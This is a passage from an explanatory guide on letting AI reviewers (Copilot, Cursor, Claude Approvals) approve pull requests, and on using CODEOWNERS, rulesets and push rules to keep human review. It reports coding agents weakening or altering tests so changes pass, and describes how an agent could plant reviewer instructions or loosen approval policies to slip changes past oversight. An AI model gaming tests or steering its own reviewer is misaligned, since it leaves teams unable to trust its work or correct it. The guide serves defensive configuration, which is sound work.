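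Until recently, GitHub and Anthropic limited their AI reviewers to comments. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said its reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". In July, GitHub still told users that Copilot always leaves a comment rather than an approval. GitHub lifted this limit on 1 September, and Anthropic followed on 23 November with Claude Ship, which uses a separate agent for approvals.

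GitHub has separate settings for Copilot's approvals, so an organization that blocked approvals from Actions in 2022 may not have blocked Copilot's. The defaults also differ, since Copilot can't approve anything until an administrator turns the feature on.

### How Copilot code review approves a change

Every Copilot review now includes an approval assessment in the overview comment, which states whether Copilot judges the pull request ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't count toward the required approvals. According to GitHub, Copilot can also submit an approval that does count if administrators have allowed it.

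This feature is in public preview, and administrators at three levels control it. An enterprise administrator can keep approvals off everywhere or leave the choice to each organization. An organization administrator can turn them on or off for all repositories, turn them on for chosen ones, or let repository administrators decide. A repository administrator can then turn them on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

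Suppose the agent has opened the tax change under Ana's own account, and the company lets Copilot approve any file in the repository. Ana requests a review from Copilot, which usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub's guide to the reviewer. If Copilot approves, that meets the company's requirement of one approval, so once the tests pass, Ana can merge the change without Ben seeing it.

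An administrator could limit Copilot's approvals to documentation so that changes to the billing code still need Ben's approval. GitHub's announcement doesn't cover pull requests that contain both permitted files and others, so an administrator should test one before relying on the limit.

Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* that, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot also doesn't review log files, SVG images or files that list a project's dependencies, such as `package.json`. An attacker can use a dependency file to bring in a malicious package whose name resembles a trusted one. GitHub doesn't document whether Copilot would approve a pull request that changes only files it skips. Cornelißen suggests trying this in a test repository and excluding dependency files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

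If someone pushes a new commit after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval "just like a human reviewer's". The comparison is ambiguous because a person's approval survives new commits by default. GitHub may always dismiss Copilot's approval, or only where an administrator has turned on dismissal of stale approvals. Turning on that setting is the safe choice in either case.

After a dismissal, someone has to request another review from Copilot, unless an administrator has set it to review every new push automatically. In that case, Copilot could presumably approve the new version without anyone asking.

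### Copilot's own pull requests and code owners

In late August 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that the reviewer could automatically review pull requests from bots. Pull requests from Copilot cloud agent, which previously got only a limited automatic review, now get a full one. Because there is no licensed user to charge for an automatic review of a bot's work, the organization has to enable a policy that lets members without a Copilot license use the reviewer, and GitHub then bills the organization. GitHub also removed the size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines.

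Five days later, GitHub announced that Copilot could approve pull requests. Neither announcement nor the guide to the reviewer says whether Copilot code review may approve a pull request that Copilot cloud agent opened. GitHub applies its ban on self-approval by account, and the reviewer has its own account, `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]`. If the cloud agent opens its pull requests under a different account, that ban alone wouldn't stop the reviewer from approving them.

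If Ana asked Copilot for the tax change and Copilot's own approval counted, she could merge the change without Ben reading it. A team that relies on the requester rule should use a harmless pull request to test whether such an approval counts before turning on machine approvals.

GitHub also doesn't say whether Copilot's approval can satisfy a requirement for review by code owners. It says only that the approval counts toward the required number of approvals, which is a separate condition. The documentation for Extra CODEOWNERS, an independent tool that lets an approved app stand in for a code owner, makes the same distinction. Even this tool doesn't let an app stand in for the owner of a workflow file, so if a team owned Ana's workflow file, a team member would still have to approve her edit.

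### How Cursor's Approval Agents decide

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, offers Approval Agents that can approve a pull request or assign it to human reviewers. A team can allow either action or both. According to Tech Dev Notes' June 2026 copy of Cursor's documentation, the agents use the team's instructions and other AI reviewers' findings to decide whether approval is safe, but they don't replace a full code review.

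An agent can start when someone opens a pull request, pushes a new commit or posts a certain kind of comment. For each changed file, it looks for a policy file named `APPROVAL_POLICY.md`, first in the same folder and then in every folder above it. On Ana's pull request, it would start looking in the billing folder and in `.github/workflows`. The closest policy has priority, but the others still apply where they don't conflict with it. The agent ignores files with similar names, such as `approval_policy.md`.

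The team can have the agent wait for two other Cursor tools, Bugbot and Security Agents, to finish their checks. If either reports a problem that needs a person, the agent won't approve. The team can also have the agent classify the risk of each pull request, and can set the highest risk level it may approve. When policies conflict, the agent follows the more specific one. If it can't tell which is more specific, it follows the stricter one and avoids approving.

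Policy files override the risk limit. If a policy in the billing folder allowed changes to tax rates without a human reviewer, the agent would follow that policy even if it rated Ana's change above the limit. Only people with administrator permission in Cursor can edit the agent's settings, but developers can change a policy file by pull request because it is part of the repository.

### How Claude Approvals decides

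Claude Ship combines three tools. Code Review examines pull requests and posts its findings. PR Steward pushes commits to repair failing tests, resolve merge conflicts and respond to feedback, but it can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals decides who has to approve the change and can also approve it. With GitHub's automatic merging and a suitable policy, a change can go from pull request to merged code without human involvement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

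The policy is a list of rules in a file named `.claude/approvals.yml`. Each rule specifies which files it covers, how many people must approve, and whether Claude may approve or only comment. It can also set conditions based on how many lines changed, who opened the pull request, or an AI model's risk assessment of the change.

According to Anthropic, Claude Approvals finds every rule that applies to a new pull request, uses the strictest one and counts the approvals. It then posts a status check showing who still has to approve, and a comment explaining why. If the policy allows it, Claude also submits an approving review. Suppose the company's policy requires two people to approve changes to billing code and one to approve anything else. If Ana's pull request changes both billing code and a workflow file, it needs two approvals.

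The rules can't take test results into account, so the company has to require the tests separately. It also has to make Claude Approvals a required check in GitHub, because otherwise GitHub will allow the merge while the check is still waiting for someone.

Anthropic recommends that most customers begin in observe mode, where the check reports the policy's decision without enforcing it. A company could run it for a month and compare the changes Claude would have approved with those Ben wanted to correct. A policy that relies on Code Review costs money even in observe mode, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*.

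Turning the feature on requires less authority with Claude than with Copilot. Once an organization has completed the setup, anyone who can merge a policy file into a repository's default branch can activate Claude Approvals there. Ana could do so with Ben's approval. GitHub can count Claude's approving review, so that file could let Claude meet the company's existing requirement of one approval without a GitHub administrator changing any rule. An owner of the company's Claude organization can turn the feature off everywhere, and merging a new policy won't turn it back on.

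### Zero, one or two seats

Anthropic uses "seats" to mean the number of people a rule requires, and the pull request's author can fill one. The number of people who have to look at a change therefore depends on who opened it. Suppose the company makes the check compulsory and lets Claude approve the tax change, and Claude's review counts as the one approval GitHub requires.

| Seats | If Ana is the author | If a bot is the author |
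|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has to look | Nobody has to look |
| 1 | Ana can fill the seat, so nobody else has to look | One person has to approve, presumably including Ana |
| 2 | Ana can fill one seat, and a colleague such as Ben has to approve | Two people have to approve, such as Ana and Ben |

If an AI agent writes a pull request and an AI reviewer gives the required approval, it's possible that no person has seen the change. If the agent worked under Ana's account, GitHub shows a human author, but she may not have read any of the change.

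With one seat, Ana can be the only person involved, which is roughly what supporters of requester approval want. This could also weaken GitHub's requester rule. If Copilot cloud agent opened the pull request at Ana's request, GitHub wouldn't count her approval, but she could presumably fill the seat while Claude gave the approval that GitHub counts.

Requiring two people provides less review than it seems to when Ana is the author and counts as one of them. Ben has to read the change, but Ana can count without having read the agent's code carefully. GitHub's ordinary requirement of one approval has the same result. A company that wants someone other than the author to take Ana's place needs a rule that specifically requires it.

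A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't start a Code Review by itself, and Anthropic warns that Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. Combined with zero seats, this could let a change merge after passing only its automated tests, or with no examination at all if the company requires no tests. The company can prevent this by letting Claude approve only when Code Review passes.

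Anthropic reportedly uses a similar scale for its own code. According to *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026), which was written with AI assistance, updates to written instructions may need no human approval once the checks pass, ordinary product changes may need one, and the highest-risk changes may need two.

### Which version of the rules the reviewer reads

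These limits are much weaker if Ana can loosen them in the pull request she wants to merge. Claude Approvals prevents this by reading its policy from the default branch. Cursor's agents use the version on the base branch, the one the pull request will merge into, and require a person if they can't determine that version. If Ana's agent edited either policy along with the tax rate, the existing policy would still apply to that pull request.

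However, the edited policy would apply to the next pull request, so someone could first merge a looser policy and then use it to merge the code. A team therefore needs to require human approval for any change to the policy file. If its current policy lets Claude approve every file with no seats, Claude can also approve removing any remaining restrictions.

With Copilot, by contrast, administrators decide in GitHub's settings whether and where it may approve, and a pull request doesn't change those settings. But Copilot reads its review instructions from files in the head branch (the branch with the proposed changes), including `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. GitHub says this lets developers test new instructions in the same pull request before merging them.

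That is convenient when Copilot only comments, but it could be a weakness when Copilot approves. Instruction files can narrow what a reviewer reports. For example, one in Anthropic's training material limits a review to five minor remarks and excludes generated files from the report. If Ana's agent added a line asking Copilot to ignore the tax tables, Copilot would read that line while reviewing the tax change.

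GitHub's guide doesn't state whether instructions from the head branch affect approvals. They probably do, because the approval assessment is part of the same review. A team can test this by adding an instruction that plainly conflicts with its standards and seeing whether Copilot then approves a bad change. Until it knows, it should have a person approve any pull request that edits the instruction files.

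Ana could also change the code after the AI reviewer has approved it. CodeAnt, which makes another AI reviewer, says GitHub dismisses its approval after a new commit, as it would any reviewer's. Cursor's agent can run again after a push, but its documentation doesn't mention withdrawing an earlier approval. When Cursor's agents and Claude submit ordinary GitHub approvals, dismissing stale approvals should cancel those too.

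| | Copilot code review | Cursor's Approval Agents | Claude Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can turn it on | GitHub administrators, within the limits set above them | Cursor administrators | After setup, anyone who can merge a policy file |
| What limits its approvals | Permitted file paths | Policy files, risk level and other AI reviewers' findings | Rules on files, required people and other conditions |
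| What a new commit does | GitHub dismisses the approval | The agent can run again; stale approvals need GitHub's dismissal setting | Stale approvals should need GitHub's dismissal setting |
| Which version it reads | Review instructions from the head branch | Policy from the base branch | Policy from the default branch |

### The four-eyes objection

Many organizations require an approval because they have promised that two people will look at each change, which is often called the four-eyes principle. The promise may be in a certification, a customer contract or an internal policy. Cornelißen objects that GitHub's rule counts approvals without checking that a person gave them. If Copilot gives a required approval, the company satisfies GitHub's rule but may have broken its promise.

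For this reason, Cornelißen doesn't think developers should make the decision alone. The company should first find the exact wording of its commitment. A machine might satisfy a requirement for "an approval" but not one for "a second person". SLSA requires two trusted persons, which rules out a machine. SOC 2 is more flexible. Mirage's engineers say companies usually meet its change-management requirement with human review, or at least with controls that prove no person can ship a change alone.

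An AI reviewer could meet that looser standard only if the person who wants the merge can't control its decision. If Ana can edit its instructions in the same pull request, she has some control. Even if she can't, she could keep revising a rejected change and requesting new reviews until one approves it. An intruder who took over her account could do the same. Ben would probably become suspicious after the third attempt, but an AI reviewer wouldn't have that reason to stop reviewing.

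Ben can also question Ana about the change and learn from her answers. She can reply to Copilot's comments, but Copilot doesn't receive her replies. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may also misread an ambiguous request the same way both times.

### The vendors' reply

Anthropic answers that teams "stay in control of where it runs and which changes need a person". Other vendors offer similar controls. cubic leaves automatic approval off by default and has a trial mode that submits no real approvals. Greptile lets a team set the highest risk level its reviewer may approve, but the reviewer can never approve changes in the critical category. A company can therefore let an AI reviewer approve documentation changes and still require Ben's approval for billing changes.

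These controls answer the objection only if the company's promises allow exceptions. If a contract requires a second person to approve every change, letting a machine approve even a spelling correction in that person's place breaks it. The controls also depend on the company choosing the categories well. An agent can write a test that treats a bug as correct behavior, as Toub found, so changes to tests may be less routine than they seem.

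A more practical reply is that human approval is often poor. Despite the objection, Cornelißen gives the example of a bot that opens 30 dependency updates a week until somebody starts approving them without reading them. An AI review that examines the changes is better than a human one that doesn't. But Copilot is a bad fit for this example because it skips dependency files. The argument works better for a lone developer who would otherwise turn off the required approval, or for a team across three continents that waits a day for someone to approve a one-line correction.

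Vendors don't present their AI reviewers as complete substitutes for people. GitHub advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with human review, and Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team merged more pull requests and reverted a smaller share of them, but nobody has independently checked these figures, and Claude's review was only one part of the team's process.

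Anthropic's own example of Claude Ship also included an additional reviewer. After a customer misunderstood some documentation, a product manager asked Claude whether a correction was under way, and Claude opened a pull request with the correction. Code Review found nothing that should block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed Claude Approvals. The team merged it that evening.

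Some vendors of coding agents reject machine approval. Charlie Labs, for example, lets agents propose and review code but wants a person to approve it explicitly before the merge. It recommends a GitHub ruleset that requires one approval from a team of people allowed to approve pull requests. An AI reviewer outside that team can still report its findings to Ben, but its approval can't replace his.

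## The case for tying approval to the files changed

A ruleset can require a team's approval on every pull request, as Charlie Labs recommends, or only when certain files change. Supporters of the narrower rule think the files a change affects matter more than who wrote it. A wrong tax rate costs customers the same amount whether Ana or an agent typed it, and a spelling correction on a help page is harmless in either case. The company should therefore work out which files could cause serious damage if changed wrongly, and require people who understand those files to approve any change to them.

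A path rule still works when nobody can tell who wrote the code. GitHub's requester rule doesn't cover an agent running on Ana's own machine, but a path rule needs only the list of changed files, which GitHub has for every pull request.

Path rules also make it more likely that the second person understands the change, because the company can require approval from someone who knows the billing code.

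### How GitHub finds a file's owners

GitHub looks for a CODEOWNERS file in the `.github` folder, then in the top folder of the repository, then in `docs`, and uses the first one it finds. It reads the version on the base branch, so if Ana's agent deletes the billing line, the billing owners are still responsible for that pull request, but not for later ones.

To prevent this, GitHub advises giving the CODEOWNERS file an owner too, and keeping it in `.github`. The location matters because GitHub searches `.github` first. If the company kept the file in the top folder and protected only that copy, an agent could add another one in `.github`. Once someone merged it, GitHub would ignore the original.

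Patterns mostly follow the same rules as gitignore files. `/billing/` covers everything in the top-level billing folder, including its subfolders, while `docs/*` covers only the files directly inside `docs`. A bare file name such as `AGENTS.md` matches in any folder. Capital letters matter, so `/Billing/` does not match the billing folder.

In a CODEOWNERS file, a later line can exempt a path from an earlier rule by listing the path without an owner. Anyone with write access can then approve changes there. The exclamation mark that makes exceptions in gitignore files doesn't work in CODEOWNERS. Two people who share a path must be on the same line, because only the last matching line counts.

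In a CODEOWNERS file, the last matching line takes precedence, a rule that is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* includes a sample that assigns security code to a security team, and infrastructure and workflows to a platform team. Its final line assigns `*`, which matches every file, to a core team. On GitHub, that line would override the others and make the core team the only owner of every file. Moving that line to the top would fix the sample.

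Code owners must have write access to the repository. A team must be visible and have write access of its own, even if every member has it some other way. If a line in the CODEOWNERS file names a person or team that doesn't exist or lacks access, GitHub assigns no owner. It also skips any line with a syntax error and ignores the whole file if it reaches 3 MB.

On older versions of Enterprise Server, the edition of GitHub that customers run themselves, one bad line disabled the whole CODEOWNERS file. Newer versions skip only that line, which keeps the other owners in place but makes the mistake harder to notice. If the billing line contains an error, the platform team still gets its review requests, while billing changes go to the owner on an earlier matching line or to nobody. GitHub highlights errors when someone opens the file on its website, but even well-known projects miss them. *Automated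 Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) searched the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found 675 with a CODEOWNERS file, 30 of which had errors that kept the researchers' software from reading them.

Microsoft warns that even a correct CODEOWNERS file is only advisory unless an administrator turns on "Require review from Code Owners". GitHub also doesn't automatically ask code owners to review Copilot cloud agent's pull requests until someone takes them out of draft.

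### What the required reviewer rule adds

GitHub released a preview of the required reviewer rule in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026. The rule lets administrators set the same kind of requirement in a ruleset. It can require from zero to ten approvals from a team. With zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request but doesn't require its approval before merging. A rule can cover up to 15 teams, and only approvals from teams with write access count.

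The required reviewer rule can require two approvals from the same team, which CODEOWNERS can't do because one owner's approval is always enough. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to login code. The rule also supports exceptions, written with an exclamation mark, and administrators can apply it to a whole organization or enterprise.

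CODEOWNERS and rulesets also differ in who can change them. An agent, like anyone with write access, can propose an edit to CODEOWNERS in a pull request. Changing a ruleset takes administrator access or a special role, so an agent's pull request can't loosen it.

GitHub says the required reviewer rule supplements CODEOWNERS and doesn't replace it. CODEOWNERS can name individuals as well as teams, and it can request optional reviews. The rule works only with teams, so it isn't available in repositories owned by a personal account.

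### Blocking changes with push rules

CODEOWNERS and the required reviewer rule both let an agent propose a change to a protected file, but a push rule can keep the change from reaching the repository. An administrator lists up to 200 paths, and GitHub rejects any push with a commit that changes one of them, unless the person pushing is on the ruleset's bypass list. GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) gives the example of restricting changes to files in `.github/workflows`.

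Push rules apply to every branch, so a developer can't avoid them by working on a side branch. They also cover every fork, and only people who can bypass them in the original repository can bypass them in a fork. They are available for private and internal repositories on GitHub's Team and Enterprise Cloud plans. Public repositories can't use them, so open source projects have to rely on review.

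Push rules are poorly suited to coding agents because they block a whole commit, including its changes to unrestricted files. GitHub says that Copilot is subject to rulesets just as human developers are. If the company used a push rule to restrict workflow files, Copilot couldn't push a commit that changed both the tax rate and the workflow. It would have to leave out the workflow edit, and somebody on the bypass list would have to make it separately.

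GitHub has added ways to make exceptions to push rules. When it released the rules, it was testing a feature that lets developers request permission to bypass one. In August, GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) announced a preview that lets administrators exempt chosen paths. A company could use this to block all JAR files (packaged Java programs) except the one its build tool needs.

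In *Push rule private beta!*, a GitHub discussion thread from the testing period, one user described a first rule that let only maintainers and administrators change workflows, to reduce the risk of someone accidentally adding malicious outside code. Another reported that a rule stopped an automated job from pushing, even though the rule was in a trial mode that wasn't meant to block anything. GitHub may have fixed this since, but a team that depends on automated pushes should try a push rule on one repository first.

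### Why tests and workflow files need protection

There is reason to protect more than the billing code, because an agent whose change fails the automated tests can make them easier to pass instead of correcting the code. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* (May 2026) warns that some agents remove tests or skip the lint step, which checks code for style problems and simple errors. Others add `|| true` to a test command, which makes the command report success even when the tests fail.

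GitHub doesn't report how often this happens. A milder case is Toub's example from the .NET repository, where Copilot altered existing tests to get its change through and the original tests turned out to be right. An agent can do this without intending to deceive. If its task is to get the tests to pass, editing a test may be the shortest way.

GitHub tells reviewers to block any change that weakens the tests until they get an explicit justification. They should check whether any tests have disappeared or no longer run, and whether the project now accepts lower coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. They should also check whether a workflow has stopped running on pull requests, or a step now runs only under some new condition. A new condition can let a change pass a required check that never ran, because GitHub counts a skipped job as a success.

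In the ten-minute review that GitHub outlines, the reviewer checks workflows, test settings and build scripts before reading any application code. That works only if the reviewer remembers to do it. If those files have owners and owner review is required, GitHub requests a review from someone who knows the files whenever they change. The owner still has to notice what the edit does, but is more likely than another reviewer to know why a test step was there.

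### Instruction and tool files for agents

Agents also read files that affect how they work, such as `AGENTS.md`, which can contain instructions for building and testing a project. If Ana's agent added a line telling agents to skip the billing tests because they are slow, nothing would break that day, but agents might follow the instruction in every later task. GitHub warns in its guidance for large companies that a single changed instruction can alter agents' behavior across many sessions and repositories.

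The same warning applies to configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Someone who edits one of these files can give agents access to a new service. GitHub advises companies to list owners for both kinds of file and require owner review.

According to GitHub's *Copilot customization cheat sheet*, many of Copilot's files are in the `.github` folder, including instructions, custom agents, and hooks (commands that run at set points in an agent's work). Custom agents belong on the list of protected files because their definitions can also specify MCP servers. Skills (folders of instructions and scripts for particular tasks) can also be in `.claude` or `.agents`, and the MCP file's location depends on the editor.

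Protecting only the top-level `AGENTS.md` leaves other agent instruction files unprotected. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) explains that a project can have more `AGENTS.md` files in other folders, each for one part of the code. Copilot's coding agent also reads `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md`.

Path rules can't control settings that can be changed without a pull request. For example, the MCP servers for Copilot cloud agent can be set in the repository's settings on GitHub, and developers can keep personal skills on their own machines. The company has to control these in some other way.

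### A configuration for Ana and Ben's repository

Suppose the company now has two teams, both with write access. Ana and Ben are the billing team. Carla and Deniz, who look after the build system, are the platform team. The company saves this file as `.github/CODEOWNERS`:

```
# Billing code and its tests
/billing/         @acme/billing
/tests/billing/   @acme/billing

# Build scripts and test settings
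/build/           @acme/platform

# Agent instructions, skills and tools
AGENTS.md         @acme/platform
CLAUDE.md         @acme/platform
GEMINI.md         @acme/platform
mcp.json          @acme/platform
.mcp.json         @acme/platform
/.claude/         @acme/platform
/.agents/         @acme/platform

# Workflows, Copilot's files and this file
/.github/         @acme/platform
```

An `AGENTS.md` file inside the billing folder matches two of these lines. The later one applies, so the platform team owns the file. The line for `.claude` also covers the policy file for Claude Approvals, so nobody could give Claude more power to approve changes without the platform team's agreement. There is no line for `*`, so files that match none of the lines have no owner.

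The company also needs a ruleset for the main branch that requires a pull request, passing tests, one approval and review by code owners, and that dismisses stale approvals. A required reviewer rule makes one approval from the platform team mandatory for changes to the files that team owns. This repeats what CODEOWNERS already requires, but it still applies if somebody breaks a line in CODEOWNERS. One approval from Carla should satisfy both requirements.

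The company doesn't use push rules because it wants agents to propose workflow edits, such as adding the billing tests. If it never wanted agents to change a particular file, a push rule would be better.

Suppose Ana asks Copilot to change the tax rate, and the agent edits only a file in the billing folder. When she marks the pull request ready, GitHub requests a review from the billing team. Carla approves first. That satisfies the requirement for one approval, but the pull request still needs approval from a billing owner. Once Ben, who is a billing owner, approves it, the change can be merged. Ben would still have had to approve the change if Ana had written it by hand or with an agent under her own account.

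Next, Ana asks for a faster version of a rounding function in a folder called `shared`. No line in the code owners file matches that folder, so one approval from any colleague with write access is enough. Deniz, who has never worked on invoices, approves the change. But the billing code uses that function, so the change could alter every invoice the company sends.

Ana's original task, the new tax rate and the edit to the test workflow, touches files that belong to both teams. Ben's approval covers the billing team, but Carla or Deniz must also approve for the platform team. GitHub records each approval for the whole pull request, so nobody can tell later whether Ben also read the workflow file. Ana could ask the agent to split the work into two pull requests so the tax rate wouldn't have to wait for the platform team. These approvals control only the merge. A separate setting determines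 whether the edited workflow can run before anyone has read it.

### Changes that matter outside the protected files

The rounding function shows the main weakness of path rules: a change outside a protected file can alter what that file does. The company could add `shared` to the billing team's files, but the billing code probably also depends on outside packages and a database. If the company protected everything that could affect an invoice, Ana and Ben would soon be the code owners for most of the repository.

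Protecting the tests is usually more practical. If a required test calculates a set of sample invoices on every pull request, it can catch a rounding mistake wherever the mistake comes from, but only in the cases that somebody thought to include. The billing team owns that test and the platform team owns the workflow that runs it, so an agent can't weaken either unless a member of the team that owns it approves the change.

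GitHub is also previewing a rule that blocks a merge if test coverage falls below a set percentage or drops by more than a set amount. This could catch an agent that deletes tests in a folder without a code owner, but not one that changes the expected result in a test, because the test would still run the same code.

As Zakariasson complained, a file's path is also a poor guide to a change's risk, and CODEOWNERS has no setting for the change's size or content. Teams can reduce the problem by keeping the list of protected files short.

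### How projects use CODEOWNERS

Few projects choose which files have owners as carefully as the company does here. Lulla and colleagues studied the 645 valid CODEOWNERS files they found, using data up to October 2024. In 244 of them, the only rule was `*`, which gives every file the same owners. Owners covered at least 90% of the files in 430 repositories, at most 10% in 127, and a share between those levels in the other 88. A single `*` rule can ensure that a maintainer looks at every change, but it treats billing code and a help page the same way.

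Broad patterns also send more work to the owners. In the year after projects adopted CODEOWNERS, the owners' review activity rose by 61%, while the number of pull requests in their repositories rose by only 27%. The amount of human review per pull request hardly changed, but more of it shifted toward the owners. The feature is meant to do this, but owners need time set aside for the work.

The data mostly predate the rise in agent pull requests, so the study can't show how owners cope with them. GitHub believes the usual routine of requesting a review and waiting for a code owner can't keep up with the number of pull requests agents produce. For less important files, a team could set the required reviewer rule to zero approvals, so that the owners know about a change without holding it up.

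The study also measured how often owners approve changes to their files. Among the 120 repositories with enough pull requests to judge, the median repository had an owner's approval on 41% of the pull requests for which the code owners file called for one. Only 15 repositories reached 90%. The researchers couldn't see which projects required owner review, so these figures don't show that anyone broke a rule. More likely, many projects use the file only to request reviews, and using it that way would give the company's billing code little protection.

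Ownership files also go out of date. Lulla and colleagues checked ten owners who were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors, and three of them had neither written nor reviewed anything there from 2022 to 2024. Ten people are too few to estimate how common this is, and some owners are managers or specialists who rarely write code. But if Ben leaves the billing team and stays on the list with write access, Ana may wait for an approval that never comes. If a path's only owner loses access, GitHub no longer assigns the path an owner, and presumably anyone with write access can approve changes there.

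GitHub offers a tool called cleanowners that helps keep the CODEOWNERS file accurate. Listing teams instead of individuals also helps, because a team's members can change without anyone editing the file.

### When the owner is also the requester

A path rule requires approval from someone who knows the code, but that person may also have asked for the change. For example, if Ana on the billing team asks an outside agent with its own bot identity to change the tax rate, GitHub's requester rule may not apply. Her approval could count as both the one required approval and the billing owner's approval, and nobody else would have to read the change.

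When Copilot writes a pull request, someone other than the person who asked for it must approve it, but this may not give each team an independent review when a change touches both teams' files. Suppose Ana asks for the change and Carla approves both the tax rate and the workflow edit. Carla's approval satisfies the required number and covers the platform team's files. The billing files still need approval from an owner, and Ana is one. GitHub doesn't state whether her approval can meet that condition when it can't count toward the required number. If it can, the change can be merged without Ben's approval, and Ana will be the only person on the billing team who has approved it.

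The company could use the required reviewer rule to ask for two approvals from the billing team whenever billing code changes, so at least one would have to come from someone other than Ana. But if Ana's approval doesn't count on a Copilot pull request, Ben can't supply both approvals, and nobody could merge the change without bypassing the rule. The billing team would need at least three people for this to work.

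A single owner causes problems even without the stricter rule. If Ben were the only owner of the billing code and opened a pull request there, no owner could approve it, because he couldn't approve his own. The company therefore needs at least two active owners for every protected path. The median repository in the study named only one individual, though some repositories also listed teams.

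## Whether the platform can tell who wrote and who asked for a change

GitHub can apply a path rule without a record of who wrote the code. But it can't stop Ana from approving her own request as a billing owner unless it records that she made the request. The other positions depend even more on such records. People who want a second reader need GitHub to record that Ana asked for the change. Those who would let her approve an agent's code still need to know that she didn't write it herself. A team that accepts machine approvals only for documentation must be able to tell a bot's approval from Ben's.

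GitHub's approval rules compare accounts, and every push, pull request and review belongs to an account. Whether that account shows that an agent did the work, or who asked for it, depends on how the team has connected the agent to GitHub.

### The accounts an agent can work under

Copilot cloud agent has its own bot account. GitHub also runs the agent, so it can tell who started each task, and the requester rule relies on that. GitHub's automatically generated release notes, which used to name only Copilot, now credit a merged Copilot pull request to the person who asked for it "with @copilot" (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026).

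Other vendors' agents can act through a GitHub App, which has its own bot identity, such as `cursor[bot]`. GitHub records which app opened a pull request, but the person who asked for the change may have done so on the vendor's website, which GitHub has no access to.

A team can also give its agents a shared machine account, which is a user account that a company sets up for automated work. GitHub treats it like a developer's account. If Ana and Ben both start agents that work as `acme-agent`, GitHub doesn't record which of them asked for a particular change. If the account has write access, its approval also looks like one from a third colleague.

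An agent that runs inside a GitHub Actions workflow can use the temporary token that GitHub gives each workflow. Its actions with that token appear under the name `github-actions[bot]`. Ordinary scripts use the same kind of token, so the name doesn't show whether an AI system wrote the change or a script updated a version number.

An agent on Ana's machine can also work under her own account, where GitHub can't tell its work from hers.

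### Which agents use which account

The same product can appear under several of these accounts. On a developer's machine, Claude Code can work under the developer's account. In a workflow, it acts as the Claude GitHub App by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, but the team can supply a different token. If the team supplies the workflow's own token, Claude Code's work appears under `github-actions[bot]`.

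Some companies may not want the official Claude app, because they have to accept all its permissions, including write access to workflow files. Anthropic lets them create their own GitHub App with fewer permissions, and Claude's work then appears under that app's name.

Claude and OpenAI's Codex can also run inside GitHub. When someone enables these agents, GitHub installs an app for each, called `anthropic code agent` and `openai code agent`, according to GitHub's *About third-party coding agents*. The audit log records what the apps do, but they don't appear in the account's list of installed apps, so an auditor who checks only that list would miss them. The policies that enable these agents don't apply to local agents in Visual Studio Code.

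Cursor's automations all act as `cursor[bot]`, according to the company's reply in a thread on its forum, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*. If a developer has linked a personal GitHub account, the pull requests an automation creates appear under the developer's name instead. Cursor was also considering letting customers choose the identity.

GitHub's page on third-party agents covers only Claude and Codex, though TechRadar's *GitHub integrates Claude and Codex AI coding agents directly into GitHub* reported plans to add agents from Google and Cognition. GitHub's rules apply to accounts rather than products, so a team that uses Cognition's Devin or Google's Jules needs to know which account opens the agent's pull requests.

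### Whether the requester rule covers agents other than Copilot

On its review page, GitHub applies the requester rule to "a Copilot pull request". However, GitHub says third-party agents have the same "security protections, mitigations, and limitations" as Copilot cloud agent, and it lists the requester rule among Copilot's mitigations. This suggests that Ana's approval wouldn't count on a pull request she asked Claude to create inside GitHub, but GitHub doesn't say so explicitly.

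Claude and Codex haven't always had the same protections as Copilot. GitHub checked Copilot's code for vulnerabilities, exposed passwords and dangerous dependencies before it extended the checks to the other two agents (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). A company should therefore test the requester rule on a harmless pull request from each of them before relying on it.

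GitHub documents no requester rule for agents that work elsewhere through their vendor's own app. By default, Anthropic's workflow integration checks that anyone making a request on an issue or pull request has write access, and it rejects requests from bots. If Ana asks for the tax change by mentioning @claude in a comment, everyone on the project can see that she asked, but GitHub has no documented rule that connects her comment to her approval of the result.

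Administrators can't add a ruleset rule based on who requested a change or whether an AI system wrote it, because GitHub's list of available rules doesn't include one. They can write a status check, but it will cover only the accounts listed in it. Microsoft gives a sample that fails any pull request opened by `github-copilot[bot]`. It wouldn't fail one from `cursor[bot]` or from Ana's account. The name also has to be exact, and GitHub calls the agent `@copilot` in its release notes, so a company that copies the sample should make sure it catches a real Copilot pull request.

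GitHub offers one approval setting for a particular agent identity. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that people could start and direct Copilot from a Microsoft Teams conversation. Administrators can require an extra approval on pull requests attributed to the Teams integration, so a repository that normally requires two approvals would require three.

It may be hard to name one requester for such a pull request because anyone in the conversation can add context and help steer the work, although only people with write access to the repository can have Copilot make changes. With the extra approval, GitHub doesn't have to decide which participant was most responsible. Ana's company would need two approvals instead of one. But if Ben and Carla had both directed Copilot in the chat and then approved the change, it could still lack an independent reviewer. GitHub's announcement doesn't mention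 excluding approvals from participants.

### The tax change under each account

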